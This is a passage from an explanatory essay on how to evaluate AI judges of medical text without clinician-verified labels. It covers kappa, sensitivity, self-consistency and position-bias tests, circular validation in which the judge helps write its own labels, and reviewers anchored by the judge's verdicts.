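# Evaluating an AI judge without clinically verified ground truth

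## AI judges in medicine and the labels they lack

An AI judge is a language model that grades or flags the output of another AI system. Medicine has adopted these judges because chatbots, note-writing tools and record summarisers produce far more text than clinicians can read. For example, a hospital that runs a chatbot for patients might have a second model check every answer and flag any that could cause harm. The hospital could then use the flags to decide which version of the chatbot to release, or which answers a nurse should look at first.

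Those decisions depend on the judge being right, so somebody has to test it. The natural test is to compare its verdicts with correct ones, which in medicine normally come from clinicians. Often no clinician has read the cases, so developers compare the judge's verdicts with whatever is easier to get, such as its own earlier verdicts, other models' verdicts, or a drug database. Medical researchers have long had the same problem when evaluating diagnostic tests, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their work.

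### Three formats

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of German hospital texts and divided judging into three formats. In one of these, pointwise scoring, the judge scores one text on a given criterion. For *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), Croxford, Gao and colleagues built a pointwise judge for summaries of patient records. It receives the original notes, the summary and a nine-item rubric, and rates the summary on attributes such as accuracy and thoroughness, mostly on a five-point scale.

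In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and picks one, for example the better organised of two discharge summaries for the same patient. In the pass-or-fail format, it checks a single text for a defined violation. The judges in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) check chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis against seven such criteria, including whether the reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to refer the user to help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) list checking a text's facts against a reference as a separate category, but this usually produces a pass-or-fail verdict too.

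A judge that does well in one format may do badly in another. When Pakull and colleagues replaced the hospital's expert panel with a well-performing judge, 57.2% of the pointwise score categories and 41.7% of the pairwise winners changed, and the judge missed 10% of the errors that an expert had marked as major or critical. Each format used its own set of texts, so the texts may account for some of the difference. Still, no combination of judge and prompt was reliable across all three formats.

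Pairwise comparison is also a weak test of safety, because one text can win even when both are unsafe. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians picked the better of two chatbot answers and also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, near the bottom of the preference ranking, failed in 6.8%. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures do not rank them by safety. They do show that even a clinician's preference is a poor substitute for a clinician's rating of harm, and a judge that imitates those preferences will have the same problem. Checking for unsafe answers therefore requires rating each answer pass or fail.

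### Why clinicians' verdicts are often missing

The most obvious reason these labels are lacking is the time they take to produce. Croxford and colleagues report that physicians needed about ten minutes to evaluate one summary, while the judge took 22 seconds and cost roughly five cents. At ten minutes each, one physician would need about 167 hours to evaluate 1,000 texts once. Using shorter items does not necessarily save much time. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports that three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 individual statements to validate VeriFact, a system that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record. That is about seven minutes of clinician time per statement.

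Willing experts can also be hard to find. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, wanted three outside clinicians to label just 50 chatbot replies but could recruit only two. Afrasyab, a physician, served as the third labeler and disclosed the conflict of interest.

Privacy law limits where patient text can be sent. Pakull and colleagues used only models that a hospital can run on its own machines, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the transfer of patient data to outside commercial servers. Croxford's team kept its judges inside systems that comply with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Such rules presumably also narrow the pool of clinicians who may read the cases, and the German panel came from a single hospital.

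Physicians also disagree with one another, and spending more on labels does not resolve this. HealthBench is a large OpenAI dataset in which physicians marked whether chatbot replies met written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the dataset's 29,511 cases. They compare this with older figures from other fields. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and only 48% on borderline abnormal tissue, and radiologists disagree at rates of roughly 30 to 40%.

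Choosing different physicians would have changed little in HealthBench, because individual leniency or strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. After allowing for both the physician and the criterion, 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Fuller case descriptions might therefore remove some of the disagreement, but probably not much, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variance.

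A judge's score can depend on which clinician it is compared with. One of Afrasyab's two outside clinicians accepted 52% of the 50 replies as suitably cautious, and the other accepted 70%. A judge that accepted 70% would look well calibrated compared with the second clinician but too lenient compared with the first.

A team with enough staff can still get clinician labels. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) had two physicians independently classify each of 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and a chatbot, and a third helped settle disputes. The team then ran its judge on the same exchanges.

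### How published studies have validated their judges

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) screened 11,727 records for *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* and found 49 studies that used an AI judge on medical text. Thirteen involved no human validators. The other 36 had a median of three validators, which the reviewers consider too few for stable estimates, and six studies did not state the validators' credentials. HealthBench, one of the exceptions, engaged 262 physicians.

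Thirty-six studies (not the same 36) reported no tests for bias, such as a judge favouring longer texts or texts from its own model family. In 27 studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family.

The reviewers' main argument is about what they call shared ignorance. Suppose a chatbot recommends two drugs together, and its training text didn't include the fact that they interact. A judge trained on much the same text has the same gap and passes the answer. If the developer then checks the judge against a third model with similar training, that model passes the answer too. The judge and the third model agree perfectly, as they would if the answer were safe, because an agreement figure counts matching verdicts even when both are wrong.

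The argument's logic is hard to fault, but the review doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because none of the 49 studies tested a judge against structurally different models trained on separate data. The argument also applies most strongly when the judge is compared with another language model. Clinicians learn medicine differently, so a judge's agreement with them is more informative, although they can also share its errors. The review is limited because a third of its studies came from preprints, proceedings and other grey literature, and its search ended in January 2026, before the Mayo Clinic study and much other work appeared.

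### Ground truth, reference standard, reliability, validity

The ground truth for a case is the correct answer, such as whether a given reply about a medicine is unsafe. Testers may never observe it directly, so they use a reference standard instead. *STARD 2015*, the reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves the term gold standard for a reference without errors. For open-ended medical text, the best available reference is usually a clinician label, which is a verdict from a qualified clinician who has not seen the judge's verdict. Because physicians often disagree, a clinician label is seldom a gold standard.

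Reliability is how reproducible a measurement is, and validity is whether it captures what it is meant to capture. A thermometer that shows 37.0 for every patient is perfectly reliable but useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested seven AI judges with two kinds of edit. Some edits changed only the wording of a text and should not affect a good judge's verdict, while others changed the property being judged and should affect it. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the judges scored 0.945 for holding steady under the first kind and 0.319 for responding to the second, and they were steady largely because they were insensitive to changes in the text.

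### A thousand answers about medicines

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chatbot answers about medicines, 100 are truly unsafe. The prevalence, or share of faulty outputs, is therefore 10%. An AI judge reads all 1,000 answers. Its sensitivity, the share of unsafe answers it flags, is 0.60, and its specificity, the share of safe answers it passes, is 0.95.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
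| Judge flags | 60 (true positives, TP) | 45 (false positives, FP) | 105 |
| Judge passes | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 (N) |

The usual measures all come from these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / N | 100 / 1,000 = 0.10 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 60 / 100 = 0.60 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 855 / 900 = 0.95 |
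| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 105 = 0.57 |
| Raw agreement | (TP + TN) / N | 915 / 1,000 = 0.915 |
| Chance agreement | (share truly unsafe × share flagged) + (share truly safe × share passed) | 0.10 × 0.105 + 0.90 × 0.895 = 0.816 |
| Kappa | (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.099 / 0.184 = 0.54 |

The choice of which outcome to call positive is a convention that varies between studies. Collaco and colleagues treat a correct chatbot answer as positive, so they report the share of faulty answers that their judge caught, 322 of 357 (90.2%), as specificity.

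The judge in the example flags 105 answers, so a developer would report an unsafe rate of 10.5%. That rate is almost exactly right even though 40 unsafe answers have gone through to patients, because the 45 false alarms offset the 40 misses in the total. A correct overall rate therefore doesn't show whether the judge flagged the right answers.

The judge in the example has a raw agreement with the truth of 91.5%, but a judge that never flags anything would score 90%, because it would be right about all 900 safe answers. Kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the agreement goes beyond what two raters would reach by chance if each flagged at random at its own rate. It is 0 for the judge that never flags and about 0.54 for the judge in the example. The correction can be large in real data too. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's criteria by type,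 the models agreed 80% of the time, chance alone would have given 65%, and kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was about 0.43.

Kappa is also limited because it treats a missed danger and a false alarm alike. A second judge that catches all 100 unsafe answers but wrongly flags 132 safe ones would also have a kappa of about 0.54, and its raw agreement, 86.8%, would be lower than that of the judge that never flags. Neither figure reflects that the second judge is plainly safer for patients.

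Kappa also changes with the prevalence of unsafe answers. If only 1% of answers were unsafe and the first judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, raw agreement would rise to about 94.7% while kappa fell to about 0.17. Most replies in Afrasyab's study received the same label, so the study reports a second agreement coefficient alongside kappa. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence in this way, but Bossuyt and colleagues warn that they are not fixed properties of a test either. A judge that detects obvious overdoses may miss subtle drug interactions, so its sensitivity depends on the mix of errors in the answers.

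Real judges can err in the opposite direction from the example, by flagging safe answers as unsafe. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a judge that labeled 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while the majority of human reviewers labeled 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged all 8 of those answers, but only 15% of its about 53 flags were correct. Eight unsafe answers are too few to establish sensitivity, and the researchers assembled a separate set with more of them to estimate it.

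In both cases, we can see the errors only because someone supplied the columns for truly unsafe and truly safe answers. A developer without clinician labels sees only the totals of 105 flags and 895 passes. Those totals are equally consistent with a judge that is right about nearly every answer and one that misses 40% of the unsafe answers.

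## What repeated runs of the same judge can show

A developer who sees only the totals of 105 flags and 895 passes can at least run the judge again on the same cases. This is a natural first test because it needs no clinicians and costs little. It measures self-consistency, which is how often the judge gives the same verdict on the same case. Frequent changes in verdict indicate a real problem, though a judge can be consistent and still be wrong about many of the cases.

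### Four ways to repeat a case

In the simplest version, the tester sends each case to the judge several times and keeps everything the same, including the model version, the instruction and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The temperature should match the one in actual use, because lowering it makes most judges look steadier. The tester should also switch off caching, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did for *Reliability without Validity*, because otherwise the server may return its stored first answer.

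Three to five repeats are common, but close cases need more. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. Most pairs were much steadier, but for 28% of pairs, more than 20% of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes reversals more likely. The study also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some of the 13.6% reflects that order rather than chance.

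It is better to keep the order of the two answers fixed across repeated runs and to test position separately by swapping them. The position flip rate is the share of pairs for which the swap changes the verdict. A few verdicts will change by chance, so the rate should be compared with the share that change when the order stays fixed. Any excess shows that the judge is partly responding to an answer's position. The swap does not apply to a pass-or-fail judge, which reads one text at a time.

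The third test rewords the instruction. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses pairs of instructions for the same decision, worded differently, and reports how often the two verdicts match. Some mismatches are due to chance variation, which has to be subtracted here too. If two runs with the same wording disagree on 4% of cases and two runs with different wordings disagree on 10%, the wording accounts for roughly 6 points. In Yagubyan's study, switching to a second template with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, though these covered only ten questions.

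A judge's verdicts can also stay the same under rewording because the instruction has little effect on them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 HealthBench conversations and replies fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped in the pairs with the Gemma model, and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may be faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such low rates. A rewording test should therefore include some changes that ought to alter the verdict.

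The last test looks for circular preferences, where the judge picks answer X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No ranking fits those verdicts, so at least one is wrong if the answers differ in quality. Only pairwise judges can fail this way, since numerical scores always produce an order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that an older judge, GPT-4-Turbo, generally produced more circles when the models it compared were closer in quality. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that people have circular preferences too. A few circles among near-equal answers are therefore less worrying than circles among answers that clearly differ in quality.

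### How consistent judges are

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of verdicts. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8. When the judges assessed whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. All three were less consistent when picking the better of two chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench dataset. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of these conversations.

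Norman and colleagues got much higher figures. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on three datasets and collected about 541,000 judgments. The 17 judges that went through the repeat test had an average alpha of 0.94 on MT-Bench, against 0.27 to 0.56 in *Rating Roulette*. The two studies used different models and different settings, and a self-consistency figure is hard to interpret without knowing the settings. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, while Haldar and Hockenmaier left the randomness on.

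Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried switching the randomness off, which makes a judge give the same answer every time. On the summaries, Qwen 3's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.2% without randomness, 79.4% for a typical single run with it, and 80.6% for a majority vote over three such runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that removing the variation hurts performance, but the drop from a typical single run is no larger than the ordinary spread between runs. The safer conclusion is that changing a setting can make a judge perfectly consistent with itself without making it more accurate.

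### Errors that repeat

Voting over several runs helps only with errors that vary from run to run. If the judge in the 1,000-answer example never varies, it catches the same 60 unsafe answers every time, misses the same 40, and has a self-consistency of 100%. Voting would not correct those misses, and comparing the judge's verdicts with labels it wrote itself would not reveal them.

An erratic judge could be just as accurate on any single run if it flagged each unsafe answer with probability 0.60 and each safe one with probability 0.05, independently each time. Two of its runs would agree on only about 87% of answers, which makes it look worse than the steady judge, but a developer could catch more unsafe answers by running it three times and flagging every answer that it flagged at least once. This would catch about 94 of the 100 unsafe answers and raise about 128 false alarms. Rerunning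 the steady judge would not catch any of the 40 unsafe answers it misses.

Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly repeatable but strongly favored answers in one position. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability (alpha between repeated runs) of 0.992, the highest of any judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988. The researchers measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 19.2 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two largest among the 21 judges.

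The consequences are easier to see on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, each with one objectively correct answer. The table gives the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position flip rate | Kappa with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% | 0.325 |
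| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equally repeatable, even though Qwen is barely better than chance and Gemini is nearly always right. The swap test does distinguish them. Across all 17 judges, the published figures give a rank correlation with kappa of about 0.89 for a low flip rate and 0.37 for test-retest reliability. The correlation for test-retest reliability rises to about 0.62 without Qwen 3 8B, so plain repeats have some value, but swaps are the better guide.

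Other researchers have measured how often models repeat a wrong answer when they answer exam questions, which is a different task from judging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The participants sampled each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. On 77% of the GPQA entries, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, but that answer was right on only 52% of those entries. Its majority answer was right on 48% of all GPQA entries, so high agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was correct.

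GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. A few of the GPQA answer keys may be faulty, which would inflate the error rate. Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent. It reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

More recent models make fewer errors, but many of the remaining errors are stable. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and varied them, for example by rewording, translating or reordering the options. They found that 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in most of these the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models missed few questions on a law-school admission test, but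 usually chose the same wrong answer to a missed question in all five samples. Medical judging may differ, but a judge whose training left out a drug interaction will presumably pass the dangerous combination every time.

### What inconsistency rules out

Inconsistency is still a useful warning. In the finance study, about 34% of the low-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the high-consistency ones. A clinician with limited time would therefore find more errors per case by reading the low-consistency cases first, although most of the errors would be in the other cases.

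Inconsistency also sets a minimum for a judge's error rate. When two runs give opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one of them is wrong. If the runs disagree on 20% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, for an average of at least 10%. By the same reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 36.7% on JudgeBench implies an average error rate of at least 18% across the two orders. Its measured error rate was 35.5%, so the actual rate can be far above the minimum.

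For scores, a similar limit applies to the correlation with the truth. Let X be the score that a judge gives a case on one run. It has two parts, X = T + E. T is the average score the judge would give that case over endlessly many runs, and E is the chance deviation on this particular run. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

This equals the correlation between two independent runs. Let Y be the true value for the case. The chance deviation has nothing to do with Y, so only T contributes to the correlation between X and Y:

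corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √ρ

No correlation can exceed 1, so corr(X, Y) is at most √ρ. If two runs correlate at 0.64, a single run cannot correlate with the truth above 0.80, however accurate the judge's average verdict is. Averaging three runs raises the reliability to 3 × 0.64 / (1 + 2 × 0.64) = 0.84 and the ceiling on that correlation to about 0.92. A high ceiling does not guarantee a high correlation with the truth. The steady judge in the example has a reliability of 1, and therefore a ceiling of 1, but its verdicts correlate with the truth at only 0.54.

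The reliability in this formula has to come from repeated runs, because other statistics called reliability measure something else. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient that reflects how strongly checklist items vary together. It was 0.52 for both the judge's marks and the correct marks, which contain no errors, so it mostly described the set of answers rather than the judge. Putting 0.52 into the formula would give a ceiling of 0.72, yet the judge's totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.92.

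Run-to-run reliability also depends on the cases. If all the answers are of similar quality, T varies little, and the same amount of noise produces a lower ρ. Zhu makes this objection to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which considers a model unfit for judging if its reliability is under 0.7. A good judge could score below 0.7 on a set of near-identical answers.

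### The case for testing without labels

Some researchers see consistency tests as useful even when human labels are available. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human labels are a weak standard because annotators disagree, overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. In two widely used datasets, annotators agreed only 63% and 66% of the time.

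SAGE evaluates a judge without human labels. It contains 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. SAGE counts how often swapping the order changes the preference and how many verdicts would have to change for them all to fit one ranking. A full run takes 19,500 judgments and can cost less than $7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 judges, was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of varying strength and on 25% when all six answers came from the same model.

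The argument is partly sound. Correct verdicts cannot contradict one another, so the smallest number of changes that would make the verdicts consistent is also the minimum number of errors. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.08 changes out of 30 per question, so at least 13.6% were wrong. Inconsistency when the two answers were swapped accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08, so the search for circular preferences added little to what a swap test would have found.

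However, consistency doesn't establish accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE because it never contradicts itself. Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 judges, SAGE scores had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two established benchmarks. The flip rates from Norman and colleagues show a similar pattern. But both benchmarks supply labels, so this evidence for evaluating judges without labels still depends on labeled data. The 13 judges also range from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation can help a developer choose among models that differ this much, but it doesn't show how many unsafe medical answers the chosen one will miss.

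The comparison with people is weaker still. Feng and colleagues gave a sample of the pairs to 20 graduate students and found inconsistent preferences on 33% of the harder ones, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But different students saw the two orders of each pair, so the human figure includes differences of opinion between people, while Gemini was compared only with itself. The same problem arises with *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling sessions. On one rating scale, a model evaluator's run-to-run reliability was 0.96, while the reliability of a single expert's rating, based on agreement among 15 experts, was 0.20. For a fair comparison, the same expert would have to rate the same session twice.

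## When the judge helps to make its own labels

Like repeated runs, a validation study can compare a judge with itself if the judge's outputs influenced the labels, but the comparison is harder to see. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call the result incorporation bias: a test looks more accurate than it is because it helped to make the labels. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) rules this out in its definition of a reference standard, which must classify patients without considering the new test's result.

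AI judges make that rule easy to break. One model can write the test cases, the rubric, the reference answers and the labels, and then grade the cases as the judge. Human reviewers don't always solve the problem, because they may see the judge's verdict before forming their own, or read only the cases where the judge disagrees with another source.

### Labels from the same model

Suppose the developer in the 1,000-answer example has the judge's own model write the labels, using a different prompt. If the model makes the same mistakes in both roles, the answers it labels unsafe will be exactly the 105 that the judge flags. The judge's measured sensitivity is then 100%, although it catches only 60 of the 100 unsafe answers. The 40 it misses are labeled safe, so they aren't counted as misses, and its 45 false alarms count as correct flags. Testing 100,000 answers would give the same 100% with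 a narrower confidence interval.

In practice, the change in prompt and chance variation would cause some mismatches, so the developer might report 95%. A figure below 100% is therefore not evidence that the labels are independent.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's grading depends on what it knows. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the answers as judges, with no reference answer, with one the judge had written itself, or with one a person had written or corrected. The table gives the judges' agreement with the annotators (kappa) for pass-or-fail grading.

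| Judge | Questions the judge answered correctly, no reference | Questions it answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, own reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

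The margins of error run up to 0.14, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. When a judge couldn't answer a question correctly itself, it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and consulting its own answer hardly helped. A self-written reference tends to reinforce the judge's original answer, whether right or wrong. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o's own reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others.

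Good reference answers can matter more than a strong judge. With human references, the small Qwen model scored 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the rest. Without them, the corresponding scores for GPT-4o, a much stronger model, were 0.46 and 0.16.

The references helped because they were correct, and who wrote them mattered less. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. A faulty reference can be worse than none, and faulty references are common. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were incorrect or badly reasoned.

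These judges date from 2024, and current models would answer more of the questions correctly. The study also covers finance and mathematics, where experts can usually agree on the right answer. Its main result probably still applies to medicine, since judges have gaps in their medical knowledge too.

### Rubrics and test cases from the same model

If a model writes the rubric, its blind spots can also affect the labels, even when clinicians do the labelling. Suppose 25 of the judge's 40 misses involve drug interactions, and the model left interactions out of the rubric. Clinicians who follow the rubric strictly will pass those 25 answers. If they label everything else correctly, the measured sensitivity is 60 / 75, or 80%. A report could truthfully call these clinician labels, so readers need to know who wrote the rubric as well as who applied it.

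A different problem arises when a developer asks a model to write test answers with a particular fault and later asks the same model, as judge, whether the fault is there. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied this arrangement with ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction. In each test, a model produced something with a specified property and then judged whether its own output had that property. On the paper's scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

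In one test, a model writes correct answers supported by deliberately wrong reasoning and later judges its own examples. GPT-4o confirmed every example it had written (a score of 1.00), while GPT-5 did no better than chance (−0.05). A developer who used such cases to choose a judge would have rated the older model as perfect and the newer one as useless. The score doesn't show whether GPT-5 wrote bad examples or misjudged good ones, and a model that tends to answer yes will score well.

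Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether models with higher self-agreement make fewer medical mistakes. They used MedMistakes-Validated, a set of realistic clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed errors by language models, and recorded how often each model repeated those errors. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of them, after adjusting for scores on a medical exam benchmark. The fitted coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, so a model whose self-agreement is 0.1 higher has about 12% higher odds of repeating a given mistake.

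This correlation covers only ten models and is fairly fragile. Its p-value is 0.036 when the analysis accounts for similarities within each model and each concept. The correlation also weakens substantially without one of the twelve tests, in which a model judges a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept was not significantly associated with more mistakes on it (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). Feng and colleagues found the opposite relation between consistency and error, though they measured consistency by swapping the order of answers and used different benchmarks. Neither result lets a developer infer one judge's accuracy from its self-agreement, and a judge's approval of its own test cases is poor evidence that the cases are right.

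To detect these problems, a reader can check which model and version produced the cases, the rubric, the reference answers and the labels. Phrases such as "silver labels" or "synthetic ground truth" usually mean that a model wrote the labels. A very high score on a subjective task is another warning sign. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, so if a judge matches 98% of the labels on similar material, the same model may well have written those labels.

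When the comparison is not a reference standard, the FDA recommends the terms positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. The arithmetic is the same, but reporting a judge's "sensitivity" against another model's labels overstates what was measured.

### Answers that the judge has already filtered

The judge can also influence the answers themselves. Suppose the hospital uses its judge to block the 105 flagged answers and then evaluates the remaining 895 with the same judge. If the judge gives each answer the same verdict as before, it flags none of them, and the hospital reports an unsafe rate of 0%. The actual rate is 4.5%, because 40 of the 895 answers are unsafe. The filter has more than halved the original rate of 10%, but the judge cannot measure the rate that remains.

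Researchers have seen this happen with search engines. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used Umbrela, an AI judge of relevance, to reorder the results of the systems entered in a 2024 competition. The reordering improved the results according to human assessors, so the judge was useful as a component. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the share before the reordering.

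The developer of a medical chatbot creates the same circularity by training the chatbot on the judge's scores, or by revising its prompt until the judge scores its answers highly. Readers will seldom find this in the evaluation section of a report, so they should check how the chatbot was built and whether the developer used the judge, the judge's prompt or a closely related model to build it.

### Reviewers who see the verdict first

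Clinicians can check the judge's verdicts so that the labels don't depend on the judge alone, but if they see a verdict before forming their own, they may rely on it too heavily, a tendency called anchoring. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay from the University of New Hampshire, cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) that tested the usual order of work, in which a system shows its assessment and a person then confirms or changes it. People usually went along with the system even when it was wrong. The essay adds that overwork and time pressure make this more likely.

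The figures from that experiment don't transfer directly to clinicians checking an AI judge, but the 1,000-answer example shows the likely effect. If the reviewers confirm all 60 correct flags and remove the false alarms, measured sensitivity depends only on how many of the judge's 40 misses they correct.

| Misses that reviewers correct | Unsafe answers in the final labels | Measured sensitivity |
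|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 60% |
| 20 | 80 | 75% |
| 10 | 70 | 86% |
| 0 | 60 | 100% |

The judge therefore scores best when its reviewers are least attentive. Developers can worsen the problem by adding the reviewers' corrections to the judge's prompt as examples. The judge then learns from labels that its own verdicts influenced, and its agreement with the next batch of labels may rise without any gain in accuracy.

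Anchoring also complicates the finding by Krumdick and colleagues that verified model answers work nearly as well as human ones. Someone can check a finance calculation step by step, whichever model wrote it. It takes more judgment to decide whether a reply to a worried patient is cautious enough, and a clinician who reads a confident "safe" label first may find it harder to disagree.

Clinicians described in a report as "verifying", "confirming" or "reviewing" the judge's verdicts probably saw those verdicts before giving their own. If the order is unclear, a share of changed verdicts well below the rate at which clinicians disagree with one another suggests that they accepted the judge's verdicts without enough scrutiny, although an accurate judge on easy cases would produce the same result. Collaco and colleagues avoided the problem at Mayo Clinic because the physicians finished their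 classifications before the judge ran.

Independent grading is harder, and the essay warns that people who score long answers without support vary a good deal and revise their criteria as they go. It recommends that experts decide which pieces of information matter for each request, and that the model only search for them in the answers. This keeps the medical judgment with the experts, though someone still has to check that the model finds the information reliably.

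### Rechecking only the disagreements

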